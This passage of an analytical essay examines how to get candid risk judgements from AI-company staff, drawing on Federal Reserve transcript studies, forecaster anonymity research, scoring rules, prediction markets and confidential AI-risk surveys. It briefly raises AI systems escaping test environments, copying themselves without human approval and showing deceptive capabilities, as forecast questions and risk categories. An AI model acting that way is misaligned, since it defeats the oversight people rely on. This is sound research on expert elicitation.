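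The evidence for better preparation is stronger than the evidence for conformity. The fall in newcomers' chance of dissenting is small and depends on the software's estimate. When the researchers instead used dissents that people had identified by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. The fall in questions is larger, though the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Editing would affect the comparison between newcomers and veterans less, unless editors treated them differently.

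Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how often a member's topics reappeared in what other members said later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. The researchers take this to mean that newcomers had more useful things to say, which is plausible, but members can also take up a topic that turns out to be a distraction.

### Did publicity improve the advice?

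Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy directly. They coded 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 as favouring higher or lower interest rates. They then built a model in which each member has imperfect information about the economy, leans towards high or low rates, and cares somewhat about looking like an impartial expert.

They also found that publicity reduced disagreement. Before 1993, governors differed from the chair by at least a quarter of a percentage point in 29% of cases. That share then fell by about 10 percentage points, after adjusting for economic conditions. Regional presidents' disagreement fell less. But in their model, members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication. Publicity led to more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, which was a net improvement if both kinds of mistake matter equally.

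In the model, this is mainly because members who want to look impartial hide their leanings. For example, a member who usually favours high interest rates becomes more willing to recommend a cut. Publicity made members less candid about their own preferences but more accurate about the economy.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers defined a right answer. Nobody observed whether the economy needed higher or lower rates at each meeting, so they inferred it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. If most members sincerely made the same mistake, the model could classify their recommendation as right. The result can therefore show that publicity brought individual members closer to what a well-informed member would have recommended, without ruling out shared error.

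Publicity also led some members to tailor their positions to audiences at home. After 1993, regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely. In a simulation, as local unemployment rose from its lowest to its highest level relative to the national rate, the typical president went from recommending an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the committee's choice to one 0.14 points below it. The model suggests that larger regional differences led to more mistakes under publicity but had no effect under secrecy. Stasavage's argument would suggest that AI companies' delegates also have audiences at home.

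### Pressure inside the room

Closing a meeting to outsiders doesn't protect participants from pressure within the group. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) found that committee members who dissented had much less influence over policy at later meetings, which helped the chair keep dissent low. They used transcripts from 1966 to 1990, so this pressure existed before the change in 1993.

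A person who dissents at a workshop on AI risk may face similar pressure from a manager or funder in the room, and keeping the press out doesn't prevent that.

People who expect publication may also move the real debate into private conversations. Greenspan visited the governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. If publicity had merely driven disagreement into such conversations, the change should have been greatest among governors, who worked in the same buildings. But Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents. Private conversations therefore don't seem to explain the whole change, though some debate may have moved.

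### Publishing part of the discussion later

The Bank of England tries to keep the benefits of both privacy and publicity by publishing transcripts only of the day on which members decide interest rates, not of their earlier deliberations. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, proposed this in his 2014 review, *Transparency and the Bank of England’s Monetary Policy Committee*, which drew on a comparison of central banks. He wanted to preserve a "safe space for genuine deliberation" before the decision, and thought it reasonable to delay publishing the transcripts by five to ten years. The Bank chose eight years, starting with the March 2015 meeting, according to the London School of Economics.

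Warsh now chairs the Federal Reserve. Ellen Meade told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that she expected him to seek more open debate at its meetings too.

A meeting on AI risk could use the same division. Participants might first discuss half-formed worries in private, then state their final judgements in a session that the organiser records and later publishes. This fits the Federal Reserve evidence reasonably well, since publicity seemed to help prepared statements most and harm spontaneous exchange most.

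The delay before publishing a transcript is harder to choose. With a five-year delay, the transcript of a December 2021 meeting would appear in December 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, and would be of little use for assessing current models. By then, an engineer on a four-year vesting schedule would own any shares granted before the meeting, but any lifelong non-disparagement clause would still apply.

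AI company staff also face different pressures from central bankers. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms, while a company can dismiss an engineer far more quickly, so publicity may suppress more disagreement among engineers than it did at the Federal Reserve. Central bankers gain by looking impartial to outsiders, but an engineer may most need to impress an employer who prefers loyalty, and doing so would make the engineer's advice more biased.

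### What closed meetings on AI publish

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and published short summaries by the chairs of its closed roundtables. The summaries include points raised in discussion without attributing them to anyone. The government also published a list of the organisations that attended, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but readers can't check whether those companies' staff agreed with a particular sentence in a summary.

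In the United States, Senator Chuck Schumer began a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" in September 2023. He said afterwards that he had asked everyone at the first forum whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that they had all raised their hands. The participants included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and because their names are public, reporters can ask them about it. But the show of hands was not anonymous, since it took place in front of rivals and senators, and the question was so broad that people who wanted very different laws could all say yes. Schumer's office also published written statements in which participants committed themselves to much more.

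The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, publish statements that participants sign. After closed discussions in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories called for "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Readers can see who endorsed this but not what the signatories disagreed about, because a joint statement contains only what everyone was willing to sign. For example, people whose estimates of the risk of a catastrophe ranged from 2% to 60% could all sign a sentence calling the risk serious.

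An assessor can learn from any of the three kinds of document which subjects worried the people present, but none of them contains a distribution of estimates or the unpublished test results that might justify one.

### Who gets into the room

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the first Senate forum because it let technology billionaires lobby senators behind closed doors. Such access benefits companies because they can present their own account of a risk to officials with no journalist or independent researcher there to dispute it. Organisers can reply that executives would be more guarded with reporters present, and the Federal Reserve studies give that some support. But organisers can exclude reporters and still invite critics, who can accept the same attribution rules as everyone else.

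The choice of participants can also determine the result. Suppose that 75% of company staff and 25% of outside researchers think current safeguards are adequate. If a workshop invites 12 company staff and 8 outsiders, 11 of the 20 will agree, and the organiser can truthfully write that "most participants" thought the safeguards adequate. With 4 company staff and 16 outsiders, only 7 would agree. A reader who doesn't know the mix can't tell whether "most participants" reflects the evidence or who was invited. The organiser could fix much of this by publishing how many people came from companies and how each group answered, provided the groups are large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

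Anonymous factual claims are harder to make credible. If an unnamed participant says that a company ignored a failed test, the company can deny it without calling any particular person a liar, and outsiders cannot ask the participant what they saw. The organiser may have checked the claim against documents or with a second witness, but readers have to trust that this happened.

Repetition can make such a claim look better supported than it is. One engineer may describe the failed test at a workshop, and three listeners may repeat the account at other meetings without naming their source, as the Rule requires. An assessor who later reads about the test in four summaries could easily mistake one account for four independent ones.

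## Are forecasts better when the forecaster is named, unnamed or scored?

Scoring forecasts against what happens seems to improve them more reliably than publishing or hiding the forecasters' names. Named forecasters have a reputation to protect, which can push their forecasts towards or away from the consensus. Economists have the best data on the effect of naming, because they have published forecasts of growth and inflation for decades, some with names and some without.

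### Blending in and standing out

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models both kinds of distortion. Suppose everyone expects AI companies to report 20 serious incidents next year, but one forecaster has private evidence that points to 40. If the evidence is exactly as reliable as the common expectation, the most accurate forecast is 30, halfway between the two. The table shows what the forecaster would predict with an aim other than accuracy. The last column gives the average forecast of a large panel whose members all have that aim, if the true number is 30 and the errors in their private evidence cancel out.

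| Forecaster's aim | Weight on own evidence | Forecast | Panel average if the truth is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as accurate as possible | 50% | 30 | 25 |
| Look well informed | 25% | 25 | 22.5 |
| Win a contest for the closest forecast | 62% | 32.4 | 26.2 |

The second forecaster wants observers to believe that the forecaster's private evidence was good. Observers who expect honesty would infer from a forecast of 30 that the evidence had pointed to 40. But the forecaster expects about 30 incidents, so the evidence will probably look 10 too high. If the forecast is 25 instead, observers will infer that the evidence pointed to 30, the number the forecaster expects.

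Observers who understand this stop taking forecasts at face value, and forecasts then become vague. In the simplest case, a forecast reveals only whether the forecaster's evidence was above or below the common expectation. If 21 and 40 are both above that expectation, evidence pointing to either number would produce the same forecast.

In a contest, the winner gains more if few others made the same forecast. Most rivals stay fairly close to 20, so a forecaster who moves a little further from 20 is only slightly less likely to be right and would share the prize with fewer people.

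The tendency to forecast close to the consensus also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because better evidence justifies bolder forecasts.

### Economists with their names on

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that named economists made bolder and less accurate forecasts as they became more established. He used *Business Week*'s year-end surveys for 1971 to 1992, which included 118 economists. For each extra ten years of experience, their forecasts of economic growth were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), a sizeable shift when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

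Experience may not be the cause. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while 11 who founded firms bearing their own names became much bolder. Lamont attributes this to owners gaining more from publicity. But the group is small, and some may have left their employers because they already disagreed with the mainstream.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) compared 1,197 growth forecasts by type of employer, using a newsletter that names the participating firms. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to win clients, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for forecasters at industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning. Employer type explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

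Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, but this doesn't prove that they exaggerated on purpose, because they may have used unusual methods or had less money for research. The study doesn't include forecasts the same people made without their firms' names attached, so it can't separate the effect of publicity from differences between forecasters.

Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, tested both findings on economists whose forecasts the *Wall Street Journal* publishes under their names. Independent forecasters were again bolder than those at financial institutions, but economists did not become bolder with age. The employer effect therefore seems better supported than the experience effect.

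### The same economists without names

About 40 forecasters answer the Survey of Professional Forecasters each quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes each person's forecasts under a code and does not release names, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Because the bank knows who the panellists are, the survey is confidential, although the bank calls it anonymous.

If being named makes forecasters exaggerate, this panel should exaggerate less. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, did not find Lamont's experience effect in the panel and suggested that a difference in the two surveys' methods could explain both results. But Mitchell and Pearce didn't find the effect among named economists either, so its absence here is weak evidence that names cause exaggeration.

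*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found that the unnamed panellists do exaggerate. For all 15 economic variables, panellists gave too little weight to the previous survey's average, which they could all see, and for most they gave too much weight to their own information. This is how people would behave if they wanted to stand out.

Panellists may have little reason to stand out in a survey that doesn't name them, but many seem to reuse forecasts they have already prepared for other purposes. When the European Central Bank asked its panel, whose members aren't named, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one. Hiding names on a survey does little if the answers come from work that carries the forecaster's name. AI company staff could similarly repeat their employer's published position on a confidential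 form.

Overconfidence could also explain the pattern, because people who overrate their own information will give it too much weight even if nobody else sees their forecasts. *Forecaster Misbehavior*, by Broer and Kohlhas, considers both this explanation and the strategic one. Gemmi and Valchev reply that forecasts by Federal Reserve staff, which remain secret for five years, mostly lack the pattern. That supports the strategic explanation, but the staff may instead be less overconfident. They also produce only one forecast for about every 40 from the panel, so a modest bias would be harder to detect.

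If panellists exaggerate on purpose, they make the panel's average more accurate. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average of their true beliefs about economic growth would have had a mean squared error of 1.14, compared with 0.78 for the average of what they reported. Averaging reduces individual errors but not shared ones, such as those from public information, so it helps if each panellist relies less on that information. The contest forecasters in the table above do better than the honest ones for the same reason. An organiser who persuaded panellists to be candid might therefore get better individual forecasts but a worse average.

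### Policymakers and stock analysts

For years, when members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee submitted forecasts, the Fed published only the range and released the individual forecasts about a decade later. Jan-Christoph Rülke and Peter Tillmann reported in 2011 that members moved their inflation forecasts away from the committee's consensus, especially members who had no vote that year. They found no herding in forecasts of growth or unemployment. *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* describes a similar split between governors, who kept their forecasts close to the previous consensus, and regional bank presidents, who exaggerated theirs, apparently to influence the decision.

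The results are hard to interpret because these members differ from private forecasters. Each member bases the forecast on the interest rate policy they think is appropriate, so two members can honestly forecast different inflation rates because they want different policies. Regional presidents may also know things about their districts that others don't.

Research on stock analysts tests the effect of removing names more directly. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin studied what happened when the data company Thomson Reuters began to carry some analysts' research without their names. Those analysts' forecasts of company earnings became less optimistic and more accurate, compared with the forecasts of analysts who were still named. The change was larger for analysts whom readers could not easily identify in other ways, as one would expect if anonymity caused it. But if the brokerages that went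 unnamed were already changing in other ways, that could explain some of the difference.

Stock analysts, like AI company staff, have employers who may profit from good news. Hong and Kubik (2003) found that accurate analysts had better careers, but so did analysts who were more optimistic than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered a company whose shares their own firm had helped sell, accuracy mattered less for their careers and optimism mattered more. Economists who forecast growth mainly want to impress clients and the press, so anonymity may affect their forecasts less than those of people whose employers want a particular answer.

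An assessor can sometimes detect that people are shading their judgements by comparing what they tell different audiences. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts with a conflict of interest gave more optimistic share recommendations than other analysts, but more pessimistic forecasts of the same companies' earnings. Sincere optimists would have been optimistic in both, and low forecasts suited the companies, which could then announce higher earnings than forecast. An assessor would have similar grounds for suspicion if AI company staff called a model safe in public but gave it a high risk of failure in a scored private forecast.

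### Answering for the method or the result

In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgement improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, asks how people reached their opinion and has a legitimate reason to ask.

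People tend to move towards what they know their audience wants to hear, and to defend what they have already said if they learn only afterwards that they must explain it. Extra effort can even make some errors worse, for example by leading people to take irrelevant details into account. An engineer who has to justify a risk estimate to a manager keen to launch is therefore poorly placed to think clearly. An outside reviewer whose views the engineer doesn't know would be a better audience, and wouldn't need to publish the engineer's name.

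Organisers can hold forecasters accountable for how they reasoned (process accountability) or for their results. Process accountability worked better in early experiments. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that accountability for results made judgements worse. In 2011 Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability had an advantage in simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

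In a much longer experiment, published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and others randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for process, results, both or neither. All three accountable groups were more accurate than the group accountable for neither. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. But people accountable for process shared more useful knowledge, which made others who read it more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

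This experiment is more informative about forecasting than the earlier ones because its participants had months to learn from their mistakes. A panel of insiders that met once would not have that chance, so there is a stronger case for judging the panel by its reasoning. The tournament's participants also had no employer who wanted a particular answer.

### Scoring without a public name

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

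Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first happens. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3, or about 0.047. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Even if the three probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be about 0.153, so 0.047 was partly luck, and a useful track record needs many more than three questions.

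The Brier score rewards honesty because forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. An engineer who believes a risk is 20% but reports 10% expects to score 0.17 instead of 0.16. Fear of a manager could easily outweigh such a small penalty, so scoring works best if the manager doesn't see the forecasts.

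Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters do best by being honest if observers commit in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. Ranking forecasters and rewarding the winner would again give them a reason to exaggerate.

Forecasts can be scored without publicly naming the forecaster. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected predictions on 82,361 questions from 284 experts on political and economic trends (the Journal of Accountancy's *Signs of the Times* gives the same total). He kept the experts' identities confidential so that fear of embarrassment wouldn't affect their answers, and could still show that on average they did little better than chance.

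Forecasters can also build a record under a pseudonym or code. According to Macro Hive's *When Can You Trust a Forecaster*, a Cleveland Fed study of the European Central Bank's panel found that some members were consistently more accurate in volatile periods, others were in calm ones, and some seemed to do better in all conditions. An assessor could give such forecasters more weight without knowing who they are.

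A published record can still identify an unnamed forecaster. If a panellist submits the same growth, inflation and unemployment forecasts to a named survey, anyone can match the numbers. To prevent this, an organiser can keep the forecasts private and publish only scores, rounded if necessary.

The organiser also has to stop forecasters from escaping a bad record by taking a new pseudonym, and to protect old records from changes. Trading Game's *Rewriting History* quotes a comparison of the 2002 and 2004 copies of a database of stock analysts' recommendations. By 2004, analysts' names had disappeared from nearly 20,000 old recommendations, and bold recommendations were more likely to have lost them.

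### Cooke's test questions

Outcomes can take years to become known, so Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to score experts on the day they give their estimates. The organiser mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

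If an expert's ranges are well judged, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall inside them, nine on each side of the middle estimate, with one of the other two below the range and one above. Cooke's *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance.

| Expert | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
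|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The organiser multiplies this calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the result as the expert's weight in the average. Narrow ranges can't make up for Expert B's calibration score, which is more than 4,000 times lower than A's. Organisers often give no weight to experts who score below a chosen cut-off. They usually publish the experts' names but not who gave which answers, so an expert can lose all influence without public embarrassment.

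Abigail Colson and Cooke tested weighting by performance in 2017 on 33 studies that organisations had commissioned. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies when calibration and narrowness were judged together. Its ranges were much narrower, but its calibration on the remaining questions was somewhat worse. Whether it is better than a plain average therefore depends partly on how much one values narrow ranges.

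Robert Clemen had found a weaker advantage in 2008, when weighting experts by performance did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be chance. Cooke objected that Clemen's test, which left out one question at a time, was biased against performance weighting. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that a handful of test questions is a weak basis for giving experts very unequal weights, and that experts who do well on them may not do well on the questions that matter.

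That second objection is serious for AI. An organiser could write test questions about unpublished results from older models, if companies supplied the answers. But staff at the company that ran a test might already know its result, and would then look well calibrated because of where they worked. Skill at predicting an older model's test scores may also be weak evidence that someone can judge whether a new model will cause a disaster.

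### Rare and distant catastrophes

Scores are a very weak test of forecasts of rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is, a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the first. It would take about 73 years without a catastrophe for that ratio to reach 20 to 1. An expert who said 0% every year would score better than either until a catastrophe happened.

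AI also changes too quickly for the yearly risk to stay the same for 73 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts or be rewarded for a correct one.

Organisers can instead score forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a company will report before June that a model escaped from a test environment. This would reveal some careless or overconfident forecasters. But accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In a 2025 follow-up to its tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

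Competition that improves short-term forecasts may not improve long-term ones. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, studied companies whose earnings the public had begun to forecast on an open website. Professional analysts' short-term forecasts for those companies became less biased, but their longer-term forecasts did not.

### Letting staff bet

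Companies can also ask staff to bet on future events in an internal prediction market. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a model fails its safety test. If staff trade it at 20 cents, the price suggests a risk of about 20%. An engineer who thinks the risk is higher can profit by buying the contract, without having to say in a meeting that the project is in trouble.

A 2015 study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts had mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts. Prices in Google's market overstated the company's prospects, but the market's biases shrank as traders gained experience and less skilled ones left. In earlier work on Google with Justin Wolfers, they found that the optimism was stronger among new employees and on days after the share price had risen.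 Employees who sat near one another also tended to make similar trades, so a price may reflect fewer independent opinions than the number of traders suggests.

Traders in a prediction market are anonymous only if managers can't look up their accounts. Many internal markets also have few traders, and offer small prizes that would hardly persuade someone to risk a career. A trader who can influence the outcome may also bet on a delay and then cause it.

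Prediction markets also depend on something close to insider trading, because the price becomes informative when people who know more trade with people who know less. Suppose an engineer has already seen a model fail its test. The engineer can buy a contract that pays out on failure for 20 cents from colleagues who don't know, and everyone can see from the rising price that something is wrong. In a public market, the same trade would use the company's secrets to take money from strangers, and could break the engineer's employment contract or the law. Even in an internal market, staff who see the price may learn something that makes it illegal for them to trade the company's shares. Keeping the market small and secret reduces these problems, but an outside assessor then sees the price only if the company shares it.

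## What have confidential surveys and interviews with AI industry staff found?

In confidential surveys and interviews, researchers at frontier AI companies have mostly voiced the worry that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can control it. Many of their colleagues now express the same worry under their own names. But these studies have reached very few insiders. A 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts included nine people from frontier companies, and a set of 25 interviews that year included seven current employees and four former ones.

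### A Delphi panel with nine insiders

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies, 102 at universities, 54 at other research organisations and 12 in government.

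The panel rated 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant estimating a 15% chance of a catastrophe within five years. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments take no extra precautions and once assuming that they take practical, affordable ones.

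On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe without extra precautions at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks that the panel expected to do the most harm.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no extra precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
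| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale's wording could move a risk across the 10% line. The team's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes a bolder headline that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the text below it attributes the figure to the experts' judgement.

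The panel didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. A single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, so the combined chance could be far lower.

### What counted as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" outcomes included more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. As a result, the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

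Some experts may have been thinking of a single disaster and others of losses that build up over time. One panellist, who had evidently spread the threshold over five years, called $20 billion a year the catastrophic level and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation "below $100B in 5 years". On that reading, ordinary fraud could add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster.

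A few such readings can change an average a great deal. Suppose ten experts all answer candidly, but nine take the question to be about a single disaster and put its chance at 2%, while the tenth adds up five years of losses and says 90%. The mean is 10.8%, above the 10% line, though the median is 2%.

The scale also makes the results hard to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for an event causing about 800 million deaths. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

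### Do anonymity and averaging remove interests?

Some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy. Saeri and colleagues argue that they limited the influence of those interests by collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate. This is partly true, because employees have less reason to please an employer who can't see their answers, and no single person can change the average of a large panel much.

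Like most Delphi panels, however, this one was confidential rather than strictly anonymous, since people in later rounds found their earlier answers filled in. Many panellists also appear among the paper's 188 authors, and more than 50 others are named in the acknowledgements, so readers know that these people took part but can't see what any of them answered.

Hiding names also leaves in place some interests that can bias answers. A researcher whose funding depends on people taking AI-assisted weapons seriously has a reason to rate that risk highly, even if nobody will know who gave the rating. Averaging removes this bias only if other people are biased in the opposite direction. In this study, experts rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, so their interests may often have biased them in the same direction.

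One of the study's results suggests that this effect wasn't overwhelming. Experts from every field could also pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure, but only 20th when the people who knew about it rated its severity. This is weak evidence because the two questions differ, but those specialists at least didn't push their own subject up the list.

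Self-selection could bias the results more than respondents deliberately shading their answers. The team invited 826 people by email or through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, and these channels have no response rate because nobody counted how many people saw the invitation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend hours rating its dangers.

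The nine insiders could have had little effect on the main results. If each had understated a risk by 20 percentage points, the average of 227 answers would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, so the same understatement would have lowered that average by 5 points if all nine were among them. Averaging would also have hidden anything alarming that only the insiders knew.

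Most of the panel had to guess what was happening inside the companies. One expert doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own, but added, "We may have some existing in private servers or private testing". The panel also assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. This judgement may well be right, but very few of the panellists who made it worked for either group.

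### Did the experts change their minds?

Between rounds, the team showed experts charts of the panel's answers, along with the written comments and summaries of those comments. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. Some people changed their ratings. One wrote about governments' and regulators' responsibility for AI that works worse for some groups: "after further reflection, I am changing my rating to highly responsible". Another kept a rating while admitting it might not be the consensus.

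These remarks don't show whether the panel as a whole changed its estimates of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report one set of severity estimates, and none of their 14 supplementary files is a comparison of the rounds. They have posted their data online, so others may be able to make the comparison.

The form already contained the experts' earlier answers, so a busy person could keep an estimate by doing nothing. Even if the estimates hardly changed, that wouldn't show that the experts had considered opposing views and rejected them. The loss of 58 participants could also have shifted the average, as dropouts can in any Delphi study.

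### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed fewer people but learned more about their reasons. In August and September 2025, they held 40- to 60-minute interviews about AI systems that could take over AI research. An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which such systems build better successors, which build still better ones, until progress no longer depends on people.

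Two earlier, smaller studies asked researchers similar questions. Owen interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might do them. Leibowich and colleagues gave five researchers a scenario in which AI did all the research, and asked what would still slow progress down. Both studies focused on what AI might become able to do, while Field and colleagues also asked about dangers, company culture and regulation.

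The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. Eleven were current or former frontier company researchers, nine were academics, three were from other companies and two were from nonprofits. The interviewers defined frontier companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the views of staff at Chinese developers are missing. A professor from China said companies there mostly think about applications and making money.

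The team recorded and transcribed the confidential interviews, removed names and described employers in less specific terms. Participants could skip questions, withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours, and review their quotes before publication. These protections probably made it easier to speak freely, but they also let participants remove their frankest remarks afterwards, and the paper doesn't show how many did.

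It proved difficult to hide identities consistently. The table of participants describes one person only as a PhD student, but an appendix names the student's university. The team also gave the anonymised transcripts to Anthropic's Claude to classify people's views, even though some participants worked at Anthropic. An insider worried about being recognised might have wanted to know Claude would be used before agreeing to take part, because newer versions of it can identify writers well.

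### What the researchers said

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said it would make other AI dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Most expected AI first to help with programming, then to take on parts of a research project, and eventually to run whole projects by itself. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and whether progress would then speed up without limit. Sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power or data might run short.

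The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't show how common this worry is among AI researchers. The team found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. They tried to include critics, but people who thought the subject silly had little reason to spend an hour on it. If half of the 182 people invited shared the worry, that half would have had to accept four times as often as the other half to produce this result. Without assumptions about the 157 who didn't take part, the share of those invited who had the worry could be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

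The sample of insiders is even smaller. If five of the seven current frontier company researchers had agreed on something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such researchers who agree would run from 29% to 96%, even if the team had picked the seven at random.

Participants were divided on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One insider said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Many preferred more openness about what companies are doing, but it is unclear how many. In the body of the paper, Field and colleagues count five people who clearly preferred openness to fixed limits, while in the abstract they write that almost all favoured measures of this kind. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) says that interviewees "universally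 agreed" on the need for more visibility. These statements may be compatible, since people can support openness without preferring it to limits, but only the first includes a count.

### Would companies keep their best models to themselves?

The paper gives two different counts of participants who expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. In the results, only 20 people answered clearly, and their answers were divided as follows.

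| Expectation | People |
|---|---|
| Companies will keep the models internal | 10 |
| It depends on the company or the government, or they will sell weaker versions | 6 |
| Companies will release the models | 4 |

Even counting both of the first two groups gives only 16, not 17. The abstract's wording is broader, since it includes governments and models that are merely good at coding, so the authors may have counted someone whose answer to the narrower question was unclear. They don't explain how they arrived at 17, so "half of those who answered clearly" is the safer figure.

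The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. In 12 interviews, people said releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten they pointed out that computing power used to serve customers can't also be used for research. But people in ten interviews expected the need for revenue and investment to push companies towards release. One insider thought the US government would step in if a company tried to keep such a model to itself, and that "the FBI would raid them".

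That remark is franker than most employees' public comments. Still, none of the published quotes reveals an unpublished test result or describes an incident inside a company, so an assessor could not have learned from them how a particular model had behaved.

### The gap between companies and universities

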